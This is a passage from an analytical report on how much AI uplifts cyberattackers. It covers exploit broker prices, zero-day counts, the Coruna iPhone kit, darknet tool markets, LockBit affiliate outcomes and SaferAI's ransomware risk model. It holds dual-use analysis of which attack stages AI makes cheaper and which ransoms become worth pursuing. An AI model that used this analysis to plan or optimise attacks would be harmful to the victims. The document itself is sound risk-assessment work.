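| Runs an attacker's code on Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 |
| Runs an attacker's code on a D-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

RAND's scale allows $10 million for an OC4 operation, the level of leading state-sponsored groups. At the prices offered, one iPhone exploit would use at least half of that budget, and an exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet device would use 1%. A state that reuses an exploit can spread its price over many operations, but each use also increases the chance of losing it.

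Exploits for equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, look cheap for the access they give. TrendAI compared Crowdfense's offers with the prizes at its own hacking contest, after which manufacturers can fix the flaws. Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit but only two to five times for a home router exploit. State espionage groups seem to be taking advantage of this. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Charrier and colleagues attributed to such groups in 2025 were on edge and security equipment.

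These lists show what brokers offer sellers, and governments probably pay more. One research firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times those listed by Zerodium, the first broker to publish its prices. Some offers are mainly advertising. The Russian broker Operation Zero, which later bought the tools stolen from Trenchant, raised its top offer for a phone exploit from $200,000 to $20 million, as SecurityWeek reported. Another supposed buyer, which advertised million-dollar payouts on its website, turned out to be the project of two convicted felons who had previously run fake intelligence companies (Krebs on Security, 2026).

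Records of actual payments are rarer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades these records by quality of evidence and counts brokers' price lists only as offers. A leaked invoice shows that the Italian spyware company HackingTeam charged Sudan €960,000. Mexico's attorney general disclosed payments totaling $61 million to NSO, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid NSO $55 million, but that figure comes from anonymous sources.

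Sudan and Mexico were paying for more than an exploit. A spyware company also supplies the program that copies messages from the phone and a system for running it. When a phone maker patches the old exploits, the company finds new ones and recovers the cost through the contract. Even the broker who bought the stolen Trenchant components agreed to pay Williams regularly for further support.

Google's latest count of exploited zero-days, by Charrier and colleagues, gives an idea of how much of this market reaches real targets. They recorded 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, and could attribute 42 of the 2025 zero-days. Commercial spyware vendors accounted for 18, which was more than traditional state espionage groups for the first time (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). Chinese state espionage groups used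 at least ten. Google attributed nine to criminals and none to North Korea, down from five in 2024.

The count is an imperfect measure of what states hold. It includes only detected attacks, so it misses exploits that their owners stockpile or use without being noticed. It also counts flaws rather than attacks, and breaking into a phone can take three or more flaws, so phone spyware may make up a larger share of the total than of operations. Still, commercial vendors supply a growing number of zero-days, so a government no longer needs its own researchers to use one.

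### The Coruna toolkit

Different groups can end up using the same set of exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone hacking kit that contained 23 exploits in five complete chains and worked on iOS versions released between 2019 and the end of 2023. In February 2025, Google's researchers saw a spyware company's customer use parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same framework on compromised Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, Chinese criminals had put the full kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

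It is unclear how the Coruna kit changed hands. The researchers suspect there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. According to CyberScoop, the security company iVerify says it has some evidence that Coruna is a leaked American government framework, which would show that state hacking tools can spread to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another set of iPhone exploits that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups had used since November 2025.

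Coruna's users were already working with old exploits. Apple had fixed the flaw behind the kit's newest method of entry in January 2024, more than a year before Google saw the first customer use it, but the kit still worked on phones that hadn't been updated. A tool therefore loses its value against people who install the patch but keeps much of it against everyone else. The Russian group delivered the kit only to selected iPhone users in a particular area, and against those who hadn't updated their phones, it was a reasonable substitute for a new one. It would have been useless to a state that wanted to read the messages of one official with an updated iPhone.

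The criminals also had to adapt the kit they had acquired, so they added a program that searches for the passwords to cryptocurrency wallets. Some comments in the program's code look as if an AI model may have written them. If one did, AI contributed the part specific to this group's purpose, while the 23 exploits came from somebody else.

### What AI adds for each state

For an operation that depends on a particular kind of tool, a simple formula shows how much an existing stock matters:

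P = s × [a + (1 − a) × r]

P is the state's chance of success. The chance that the operation succeeds given a working tool is s, the chance that the state already has one when it needs it is a, and the chance of building or buying a replacement in time is r. An AI system that only helps to make tools raises r, say from r₀ to r₁. The uplift is then:

U = s × (1 − a) × (r₁ − r₀)

As an invented example, suppose that a state with a working tool has an 80% chance of success, and that AI raises the chance of getting a working tool in time, when the state lacks one, from 30% to 70%. If the state's existing tool is 90% likely to work, AI raises its chance of success by 3.2 percentage points. If a patch cuts that likelihood to 20%, the gain is 25.6 points. A state with no tool gains 32 points from the same AI system, ten times as much as the state whose tool is 90% likely to work.

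While the governments that buy from Trenchant still had exclusive use of the eight components, a model that could write equivalent ones would have added almost nothing to their operations. After the theft, the same model could have saved them months of work on replacements, though the gain would be modest if they had other exploits for the same targets. Ablon and Bogart think a few backups may be enough, because exploits last a long time and others rarely find them. A leading power probably gains most from AI when it loses many tools at once or faces a target that none of its tools work against.

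The owner of the *Phrack* workstation is a good test case for a state that relies on contractors. This hacker already had private malware and a collection of free tools, so a model that wrote another remote-control program would have been of little use. The hacker instead relied heavily on AI services that translate code, such as from Rust to C or from Go to Python. TrendAI points out that this can help old malware get past detection rules written for a particular language. In the formula, that raises *a*, because AI complements the existing toolchain by making a tool that defenders had learned to recognise usable again.

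TrendAI's analysis of the workstation doesn't show whether the translated tools led to more successful intrusions. A programmer could have done the same work, and i-Soon's programmers were cheap. AI may therefore increase the number of operations more than their success rate. If it halved the labour needed to hack an inbox, a contractor could charge less and police bureaus could order more. The number of attempts, A in the risk model of Murray and colleagues, would then rise even if the chance of success per attempt stayed the same.

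Sudan, for example, bought spyware from HackingTeam. As long as the product worked, an AI system that could write similar spyware would have saved Sudan up to €960,000 but given it few new abilities. If HackingTeam had refused to sell, the case would be more like the 32-point one, though the gain could be smaller for two reasons. First, a state that bought spyware because it had few hackers would also have few people able to direct an AI system, test its output and run the operation, so r₁ might be well below 70%. Second, the state could buy from another seller. Operation Zero advertises that its end user is "a non-NATO country", and Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. If they were right, r₀ was already high for a state with money.

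But a zero-day alone would not have replaced HackingTeam's product. Sudan would still have needed the spyware, the servers and a supply of new exploits as phone makers fixed old flaws. A refusal therefore hurts a state that wants a finished product much more than one that only needs an exploit to add to its own malware. For a state that wants a finished product, AI that can supply and maintain the rest of it would be worth more than AI that finds one more flaw.

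## When an advertised tool is a real alternative

A tool belongs in an attacker's baseline only if that attacker could have used it. The attacker would have to find the seller, afford the price, trust the product, operate it, and use the result to get money or whatever else they want. An advertisement shows only that someone is trying to sell something. An assessor who counts every advertised tool will overstate what attackers can do without AI, and so understate uplift.

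### Why a cheap offer may be worthless

In 2009, Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, asked why criminals sold stolen goods so cheaply. Criminals then traded on open chat channels, where a stolen card number cost between 50 cents and $12 even if it gave access to several thousand dollars. A thief who couldn't cash in the card himself should have found someone to do it for less than 99% of the proceeds. Herley and Florêncio explained the low prices with four premises:

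1. The seller knows more than the buyer. He knows whether he means to deliver at all, how much is in the account and how many other people have bought the same login. Some phishing kits contained hidden code that sent every stolen password to the kit's author as well as its user.
2. An honest seller can't prove that he is honest. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a bank balance, and a buyer who secures an account by changing its password usually triggers an email to the owner.
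3. Many sellers cheat. In one study that Herley and Florêncio cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that real card numbers pass.
4. A cheated buyer has no remedy. He can't get a refund, and a seller with a bad name can come back under a new one.

These are the conditions for what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Suppose sellers value their goods at anywhere from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and buyers value each good at 50% more than its seller does. At a price of $60, only sellers who value their goods at $60 or less will sell. Those goods are worth an average of $30 to sellers and $45 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $60. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades.

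Some people do buy, and Herley and Florêncio treat the money buyers lose to cheats as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card could yield $350 in fraud, but banks stop 90% of it, leaving $35. If the card sells for $3.50 and buyers want to double their money, they must expect $7 back. That is a fifth of $35, so only one offer in five can be genuine.

The 90% is an assumption, though. If banks stopped 98% of the fraud, a card would yield $7 on average, and the price would make sense even if every seller were honest. So we can't tell from a low price whether the offer is a fraud or the goods are just hard to turn into money. Either way, the offer adds little to the buyer's baseline.

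Herley and Florêncio expected the tax to split criminals into two tiers: gangs that avoid it by dealing repeatedly with partners who have delivered before, and newcomers who pay it because they have no such partners.

### How criminals made trading safer

Yet Allodi, Corradin and Massacci point out in *Then and Now* that criminals do buy tools that work. They attribute this to a move from chat channels to forums, where traders have to register, leave searchable feedback and answer to moderators who can ban cheats.

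A forum can have reputation scores, ranks and "verified vendors" and still leave its users unable to tell cheats from honest traders. Allodi and colleagues found this when they analysed the leaked database of Carders.de, a mainly German-language forum for stolen cards. They also infiltrated a busy Russian-language forum for attack tools and found it much better regulated. Their evidence for that forum is more limited, because downloading the whole forum would have exposed them.

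Many markets also offer escrow, in which the market holds the buyer's payment until he confirms that he has received the goods. This protects him from a seller who sends nothing. It protects him less from a hidden backdoor or a login that the seller has also sold to others, because he may discover these only after releasing the money. He must also trust the market with his payment, and the operators of one large market, Evolution, stole their customers' funds.

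Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, expected strangers to trade standard products anonymously, such as a service that floods a website with traffic, because a dissatisfied buyer can easily switch sellers. Custom malware requires more trust and cooperation, so they expected criminals to write it themselves or trade it in smaller, invitation-only markets. If that is right, a newcomer can find plenty of working services and still lack the ones that a serious intrusion depends on.

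### What buyers actually bought

Van Wegberg and colleagues tested this on eight anonymous marketplaces, including Silk Road and AlphaBay, using data from 2011 to 2017. They worked out which components a criminal business needs, labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a classifier to sort about 44,000 listings. To estimate revenue, they counted each buyer review as one sale at the item's price on the date of the review.

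| Component | Listings | Minimum revenue | Best sellers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7.9 million | Card numbers, stolen card details, guides to making money |
| Websites | 664 | $286,000 | Web development, proxies, access to hacked servers |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 | Two brands of ransomware, Stampado and Philadelphia |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 | Tutorials, code and ready-made set-ups for the Zeus botnet |
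| Exploits | 115 | $18,000 | Exploits for Microsoft Office and web browsers |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,200 | Virtual servers, hidden websites |
| Customer support for dealing with victims | None found | – | – |

Cash-out made up about 93% of the revenue from components, but most of that category would have been no use to someone with a ransom to launder. Its best-selling group was computer-generated card numbers that no bank had issued, followed by stolen card details, though some vendors exchanged Bitcoin for cash. The exploits were mostly basic, with a median price of about $5.

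The true revenue was higher, because not every buyer leaves a review. The same method puts AlphaBay's total sales, including drugs, at $223 million, about half the $450 million in deposits that American prosecutors estimated. Even if malware sales were twice the table's figure, they would be tiny compared with the $1 billion that the FBI estimated criminals earned from ransomware in 2016. Van Wegberg and colleagues infer that would-be extortionists could not build a business just by buying the parts.

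Successful gangs may also have bought their parts elsewhere. By its own account, the study leaves out affiliate programmes, subscriptions and offers in languages other than English, and ransomware operators mostly recruit through affiliate programmes. The data are therefore good evidence of what a stranger could buy on an open market but weak evidence of what LockBit's affiliates could get.

For *The Ransomware-as-a-Service economy within the darknet* (2020), Meland and colleagues observed darknet markets and forums for two years. They found few offers of rented ransomware compared with other illegal digital goods, and those offers were often of doubtful authenticity. LevelBlue's *An assessment of ransomware distribution on darknet markets*, an undated company study, counted 98 products from 41 vendors and 504 sales in four months. The average price was $56, which implies total sales of roughly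 $28,000. One product sold 62 times at $14. These figures don't show whether any buyer collected a ransom.

Sales data from Genesis Market, an invitation-only site for stolen profiles that let a buyer impersonate someone online, show how far supply can exceed demand. *Know Your Cybercriminal* used access gained through an affiliated community to measure sales directly instead of relying on reviews. *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale* reports that buyers took 71% of the North American profiles but only 17% of the European ones, which made up 62% of the supply. A count of listings would have made the European trade look about five times as large as the North American one, although similar numbers were sold.

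The most recent data come from RAMP, a Russian-language forum that the FBI seized in January 2026. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP* analysed a leaked database covering November 2021 to January 2024, with 7,707 users and 14 ransomware programmes. RAMP is much better evidence of a real supply than a $14 program because, unlike the markets in the earlier studies, it hosted known operators such as AvosLocker, which advertised for affiliates and for access to company networks.

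The database shows fewer completed deals than Comparitech suggests. The forum's 1,899 private conversations, which Comparitech calls the "transaction layer", average only two messages each. Comparitech's example of a complete negotiation, over access to a South Korean company, had three replies and no reported payment. The traders may have finished the deal elsewhere or dropped it. Comparitech also takes a $100,000 advertisement for a zero-day as a sign that such exploits circulate on the forum, but the advertisement alone doesn't show that the exploit existed.

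### Vetting, police and skill

A seller also has to decide whether to trust a buyer, who could be a cheat, a researcher or a police officer. Some ransomware operators vet applicants, and others ask for money first. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, affiliates paid thousands to join LockBit before the police operation and $777 afterwards. A deposit keeps out people who aren't serious, but it also exposes newcomers to the fraud that Herley and Florêncio describe. On RAMP, some buyers offered network brokers a share of future profits instead of cash, which only works if the broker trusts the buyer.

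Vetting is not always as strict as operators claim. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, LockBit's operator apologised and announced that he had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed, built 127 more attacks and received several ransoms.

Language further limits a buyer's choices. RAMP's users wrote thread titles in Russian, English and Chinese, but 92% of the trading posts on Carders.de were in its German section. A buyer can easily translate an advertisement, but will find it harder to pass for an insider in a private conversation in a foreign language, or to notice inconsistencies in a seller's story.

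Buying also leaves records with other people. The National Crime Agency reported that when British police and their partners took over LockBit's servers, they obtained information on all 194 affiliates. Affiliates who logged in found a message, addressed to them by username, saying that police had their victims' details, the sums they had extorted and their chats, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*. A supplier's mistakes could thus expose even a careful affiliate. Some affiliates also left evidence themselves. Axios' *Zoom in* (2025) recounts that Mikhail Vasiliev, an affiliate arrested in Canada in 2022, had kept a file called "TARGETLIST" and screenshots of his conversations with LockBit's leader.

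Customers can lose a service even if police never identify them. Thomas, Huang and colleagues write that criminals who build their business from bought components create "fragile dependencies". The loss of one component can stop the whole operation. LockBit's average number of monthly attacks in the UK fell by 73% after the takeover. An assessor should therefore ask whether a service exists today and whether it is likely to survive for as long as the attack takes.

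Buyers who get past all this still need skill. The National Crime Agency's figures show where LockBit's 194 affiliates stopped:

| How far they got | Affiliates |
|---|---|
| Joined but never built an attack | 46 |
| Built an attack but never negotiated with a victim | 29 |
| Negotiated but apparently received no ransom | 39 |
| Received at least one ransom | 80 |

Some of the 46 may have lost interest, and some of the 29 may have tried to break in and failed. Help with hacking might have changed the outcome for people in either group. It would have done much less for the 39 who had already started negotiating, since their victims could restore the files from backups or refuse to pay.

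### Four attackers

A teenager who knows no other criminals has free security tools, leaked ransomware and many offers he can't judge. He might also join a public programme, if he can pay the fee and doesn't fall for an impostor. AI can help with the skill he lacks by translating a forum, explaining how to configure a program, looking for hidden code in it and suggesting what to try next inside a network. But it can't vouch for him to a broker, make a stranger honour a deal or give him a reliable launderer.

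Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to cybercrime value the social connections they make while learning as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot supplies only the knowledge. The teenager's baseline should consist mostly of free tools, with rented ransomware discounted to reflect how rarely people like him make money from it.

An experienced affiliate has already overcome most of these obstacles. Operators know his record, brokers offer him their better access and he has laundered money before, so his baseline includes nearly everything on the market. AI hardly changes what he can buy. It may let him work on more networks at once or do without a partner who used to take a share. He still depends on victims who pay, launderers who don't steal from him and an operator whose servers the police haven't seized. If the police seize the servers, he can take his skills to a competing operator,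 though he may lose his reputation if a list of affiliates is published.

An ideologically motivated group that wants to disrupt or embarrass an organisation may spend money on an attack, but it isn't trying to make any. It doesn't need a negotiator or a launderer, and if it only wants to destroy files, it doesn't need a way to unlock them. Leaked ransomware is therefore a more complete alternative for this group than for an extortionist. A ransomware programme suits the group badly because the operator earns a commission on ransoms and has no reason to keep an affiliate who never collects any.

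The group's main difficulty is likely to be getting access to its target. An extortionist can choose among whatever networks brokers are selling, but the group wants one particular organisation. Some RAMP users were looking for access to the Indian government or to one country's road cameras, which few brokers could provide. AI can translate the documents the group steals, but it adds little by writing malware that the group could download. Help in breaking into the chosen network would add much more, because the group may have nowhere to buy that access.

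A sanctioned state has money and staff, and its hackers have little fear of arrest at home, but many sellers won't deal with it openly. The closest well-documented case is Evil Corp, a criminal gang. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that US sanctions in 2019 made it effectively illegal for American organisations to pay the gang a ransom, and that the gang has since used several different kinds of ransomware. A National Crime Agency official told Computer Weekly that one member, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, became a LockBit affiliate, created attacks against at least 60 victims and tried to extort $100 million. LockBit's operator had always denied working with Evil Corp.

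A state could hide behind intermediaries in the same way, so sanctions make buying slower and riskier, but the market still belongs in the state's baseline. The state is more certain to lose the seller's support, since a company that doesn't know its real customer can't help that customer when a tool breaks. AI could replace some of this support by repairing and adapting tools the state already has, and it could check purchased code for traps. But a state that wants money still has to get the proceeds past exchanges and investigators who are looking for it, and better malware doesn't help with that.

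## How the uplift estimate changes when attackers can buy

An attacker who has several ways to carry out an attack will presumably choose the one he expects to gain most from. If buying tools is one of them, his uplift is the difference between his best option with AI and his best option without it:

U = V(best option with AI) − V(best option without AI)

The value of an option, V, is what he can expect to gain from it:

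V = p × G − C

Here p is the chance of success, G is the payoff from a success, and C is the attacker's cost in time and money. The subtraction is the same as in the first section, but it now measures the attacker's expected gain, and he chooses his method freely in both terms.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose an extortionist would collect $220,000 from a successful attack. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) He has four options:

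| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tools himself | 5% | $11,000 | $0 |
| Buy the tools | 20% | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Use AI alone | 25% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Use AI and bought tools together | 30% | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Without AI, the attacker would buy tools and expect to gain $40,000. With AI, he would use it alongside the bought tools and expect $60,000, so the uplift is $20,000. An assessor who ignores purchases would compare AI alone with home-made tools and report an uplift of $50,000.

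Now suppose the AI is much better at guiding him through a break-in with professional tools than at writing tools, and the AI and professional tools together are worth $120,000 to him. His best option without AI is still worth $40,000, so the uplift is $80,000. The assessor who ignores purchases would still report $50,000, which is now too low.

The two estimates agree when the combination is worth $90,000, the sum of what AI and the bought tools are worth separately. Below $90,000, AI and the bought tools are mainly substitutes, and being able to buy lowers the uplift. Above it, they are complements, and being able to buy raises the uplift. (If home-made tools had a positive value, the assessor would subtract it from the $90,000.)

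The example also assumes that sellers always deliver. If half of them cheat, buying without AI is worth $18,000. A cheated buyer who has AI can fall back on using it alone, so having both options is still worth $54,500. The uplift is then $36,500, which is between the estimate that ignores purchases and the one that assumes they always work.

AI can be a substitute at one stage of an attack and a complement at another. An assessor has to go through the attack stage by stage to find out which effect is larger.

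### Nine scenarios

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published a model that does this. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts its method among the few foundations of the field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the four factors introduced earlier: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

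| Attacker's level | Attack | What the attacker buys or rents, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | – |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Stolen logins |
| OC2 | Phishing with an infostealer, to sell the stolen logins | – |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank or other company with traffic | Possibly a botnet |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small business | Ransomware service |
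| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Ransomware service |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | – |
| OC4 | Sabotage of an electricity company serving several states | – |
| OC5 | Espionage against an aerospace and weapons company | – |

Purchases are therefore part of the baseline in at least three of the nine scenarios.

The baseline is meant to describe a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve even the easiest test tasks in the study. Each scenario's baseline rests mainly on historical data, and Murray and colleagues had an expert review it. They report in a companion paper on the method that they tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and that he objected to all three.

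To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI of a given ability. They defined ability by the hardest task the AI could solve in one of two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking exercises) or BountyBench (which uses real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them). For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to break into a company if the group had an AI that could solve a certain exercise and every easier one. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and answered again.

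This required 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked only on ransomware against a small business. For the other eight scenarios, all the estimates of AI's effect came from simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values. A computer simulation then combined the ranges into a distribution of annual damage.

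The simulated experts also worked on the small-business scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the human experts'. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the model understates uplift there.

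### An affiliate with and without AI

The small-business scenario already assumes that the attacker rents ransomware, so the model estimates what AI adds for an attacker who already has it. The attacker is a group of about ten people with resources of around $1 million, working mainly as an affiliate of larger ransomware operators. The group breaks into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through publicly known flaws in internet-connected systems, then steals and locks their data.

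| Baseline input | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds technically | 6.4% | – |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 30% | 15% to 50% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Expected ransom per technical success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |

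Many of these inputs are informed guesses. To get the figure of ten groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, assumed about 200 were groups of this size, and estimated how many of those would use this method on this kind of target. They multiplied the inputs, rounding the damage per success to $800,000, and got about $102 million of damage a year.

The scenario describes ransoms of around $100,000, and the calculations below use that figure as a typical ransom. The table's average of $165,000 per victim is higher, even though it includes victims who pay nothing, because Murray and colleagues assumed that a few very large payments raise the average among those who pay to $550,000.

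An AI that only writes ransomware can't improve this group's chance of obtaining its ransomware, exploit code and servers, because that chance is 100% in the model with or without AI. Better ransomware could still help later, for example by getting past antivirus software. In the model, this would be a higher chance of running the ransomware on the victim's computers.

The group could also use the AI to stop paying its operator. With 200 attempts a year, it would have about 13 technical successes and collect about four ransoms, worth roughly $384,000. An operator who takes 20% would get $77,000, leaving the group $307,000. An AI that completely replaced the operator would therefore raise the group's income by 25%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the operator's share pays for more than the ransomware itself, and leaked ransomware is already free.

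An AI that did half of the hands-on work could be worth much more. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The expected effort per attempt is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days

They rounded this to five. With six of the ten members working on attacks five days a week, the group could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues thought a group of ten would struggle to manage that many, so they set a realistic ceiling of three a week, or about 150 a year. (Their final figure of 200 also reflects other estimates, based on past attacks and on how often a group needs to be paid.)

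If AI halved the work per attempt, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 300. If the group's actual attempts also doubled, from 200 to 400, its income after paying the operator would rise by $307,000. That is four times what it could gain by dropping the operator, whatever the size of the ransom. This assumes that victims would be just as likely to pay, that the group's success rate would stay the same, and that it could manage twice as many attacks. The ceiling of three a week already allows for delays and poor coordination, which AI might not reduce.

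The two uses of AI also differ in the harm they cause. If the group dropped its operator and changed nothing else, victims would lose as much as before, and the group would keep more of the money. If all ten groups doubled their attempts, the annual damage would double to about $204 million. Measuring uplift by the attacker's profit will therefore give a different answer from measuring it by harm.

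### Victims who were not worth attacking

An attacker can also do nothing and neither gain nor lose money, so he will leave a company alone if he expects an attack on it to lose money.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that many poorly protected companies have escaped attack because there are too few skilled attackers, and that the risk of arrest deters some of the people who have the skills. AI would lower the cost of each additional attack by doing some of the skilled work, and might also make attackers harder to identify.

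SaferAI's inputs give a rough idea of how small a ransom would be worth pursuing. Murray and colleagues put the pay of a Russian cybersecurity professional at $30,000 a year, or about $120 per working day, so 4.25 days of work cost $510. The group collects a ransom from about 1.9% of its attempts and keeps 80% of it. To cover the cost of the work, the ransom has to be at least:

$510 ÷ (0.064 × 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ $33,000

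This would fall to about $27,000 without an operator to pay, and to about $17,000 with half the hands-on work. All three figures are too low, because they leave out the risk of arrest, the four members who don't work directly on attacks, and other expenses. They also assume that smaller companies are no easier to break into. Even so, they suggest that saving labour would make more small companies worth attacking than free ransomware would.

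### Bottlenecks in cost and in probability

A bottleneck can be a stage that takes a lot of work or one where many attempts fail. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind focus on the first kind. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages of each that had traditionally required the most resources. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's resources.

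Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of these expensive stages. One measure they propose is to compare how long a task takes an AI with how long it takes a person using other tools. This works well for hands-on tasks, but it can exaggerate the saving at a stage where attackers can buy what they need. If a programmer needs three weeks to write a program that sells for $500, an AI that writes it in an hour saves a buyer no more than $500 and the trouble of finding a seller. An assessor should use the cost of writing the program only for attackers who can't buy it.

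In their own test, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking exercises, and it solved 11. It did best on tasks such as avoiding detection, solving 40% of them, but solved only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That fits the affiliate example, where labour was important, but much stronger models have since appeared.

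SaferAI's model measures bottlenecks by probability. Since the chances of success at each step multiply, an AI that raised one step's chance from 50% to 100% would double the overall chance. Raising a step's chance from 80% to 100% would increase the overall chance by only a quarter.

The table gives these limits and the simulated experts' most likely values for the main steps. "2025 AI" means an AI with the best benchmark results available to Murray and colleagues in October 2025. "Stronger AI" means one that can solve the hardest tasks they used from both benchmarks, and it is probably the better guide to late-2026 models.

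| Step | Baseline | Largest possible multiplier | 2025 AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain ransomware, exploit code and servers | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Break in | 60% | 1.67 | 66% | 77% |
| Run programs on the victim's computers | 50% | 2.00 | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator privileges | 70% | 1.43 | 76% | 82% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 1.54 | 70% | 71% |
| Lock the data | 80% | 1.25 | 82% | 84% |
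| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 3.33 | 34% | 30% |

The first step is the easiest for an affiliate to outsource, and AI can't improve it at all. AI has more room to improve breaking in and working inside the network. The simulated experts expected some help there but thought the victim's defences would limit it. For example, an attacker can't move to a backup server that isn't connected to the rest of the network.

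Payment is the step least likely to succeed, so an AI that made every victim pay would more than triple the group's income. The simulated experts predicted that AI would make little difference, because whether a company pays depends mostly on its finances, backups, insurance and policies. The human experts were more divided. Some thought AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands, while others thought professional negotiators would do better than the AI.

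Differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little. Murray and colleagues didn't ask for estimates of steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Yet the most likely value for exploring the network went from 85% in the baseline to 81% with 2025 AI, and the value for getting stolen data out went from 85% to 91%. These changes presumably come from the way the simulation handles uncertainty, and the rise from 65% to 70% for moving between machines could easily have the same cause.

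### What the model found

The simulated experts expected AI to increase the number of attempts much less than the labour calculation allows. Their most likely value rose from 200 attempts a year to 215 with 2025 AI and 250 with stronger AI. They reasoned that more attempts would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure, and that people would still have to check the AI's work. Some human experts expected AI to save a lot of time finding flaws and writing exploits, which they considered the slowest parts of the job. Others doubted that groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. A doubling is therefore better treated as an upper limit for an AI that halves the work than as a forecast.

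The number of groups rose from 10 to 12 and then 18. Some human experts argued that AI would attract few newcomers because the hardest part is getting accepted as an affiliate, which takes more than technical skill. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code instead of working with an operator. Still others objected that victims are less likely to take an unknown group's threats seriously. If the newcomers could succeed alone, AI would be worth more to them than to an existing affiliate, because it would replace help they couldn't buy.

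The most likely annual damage in this scenario was about $103 million with 2025 AI (range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million with stronger AI (range $30 million to $2.9 billion). The baseline of $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided simulated distribution, so the small gap between them doesn't show that 2025 AI had almost no effect. When Murray and colleagues compared the averages of simulated distributions, they found an increase.

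2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in the OC1 phishing scenario, where, according to the simulated experts, AI could already help attackers research victims and write personalised emails. Stronger AI raised the damage further. But Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between attackers' skill and their uplift. The largest contributor among the four factors varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

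Damage fell in two scenarios: ransomware against a large company and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts suggested that AI misleads skilled attackers or slows them down. But they also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with less weight on very large losses, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect. Murray and colleagues think both played a part, so the fall is weak evidence that AI would make these attackers less dangerous.

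The model also gave no clear sign that AI helps ransomware groups move from small companies to large ones. The number of groups attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large companies barely changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the model's exact figures. They think it is more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first, and for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

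*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview would lead to $8.25 billion in harm, assuming that it adds 10% to the number of affiliate ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses and that 30% of the added attacks succeed. The estimate rises in proportion to the number of added attacks, so an increase of 20% instead of 10% would double the harm. The total is far larger than SaferAI's, at least partly because SaferAI's scenario covers only about ten groups using one method of entry.

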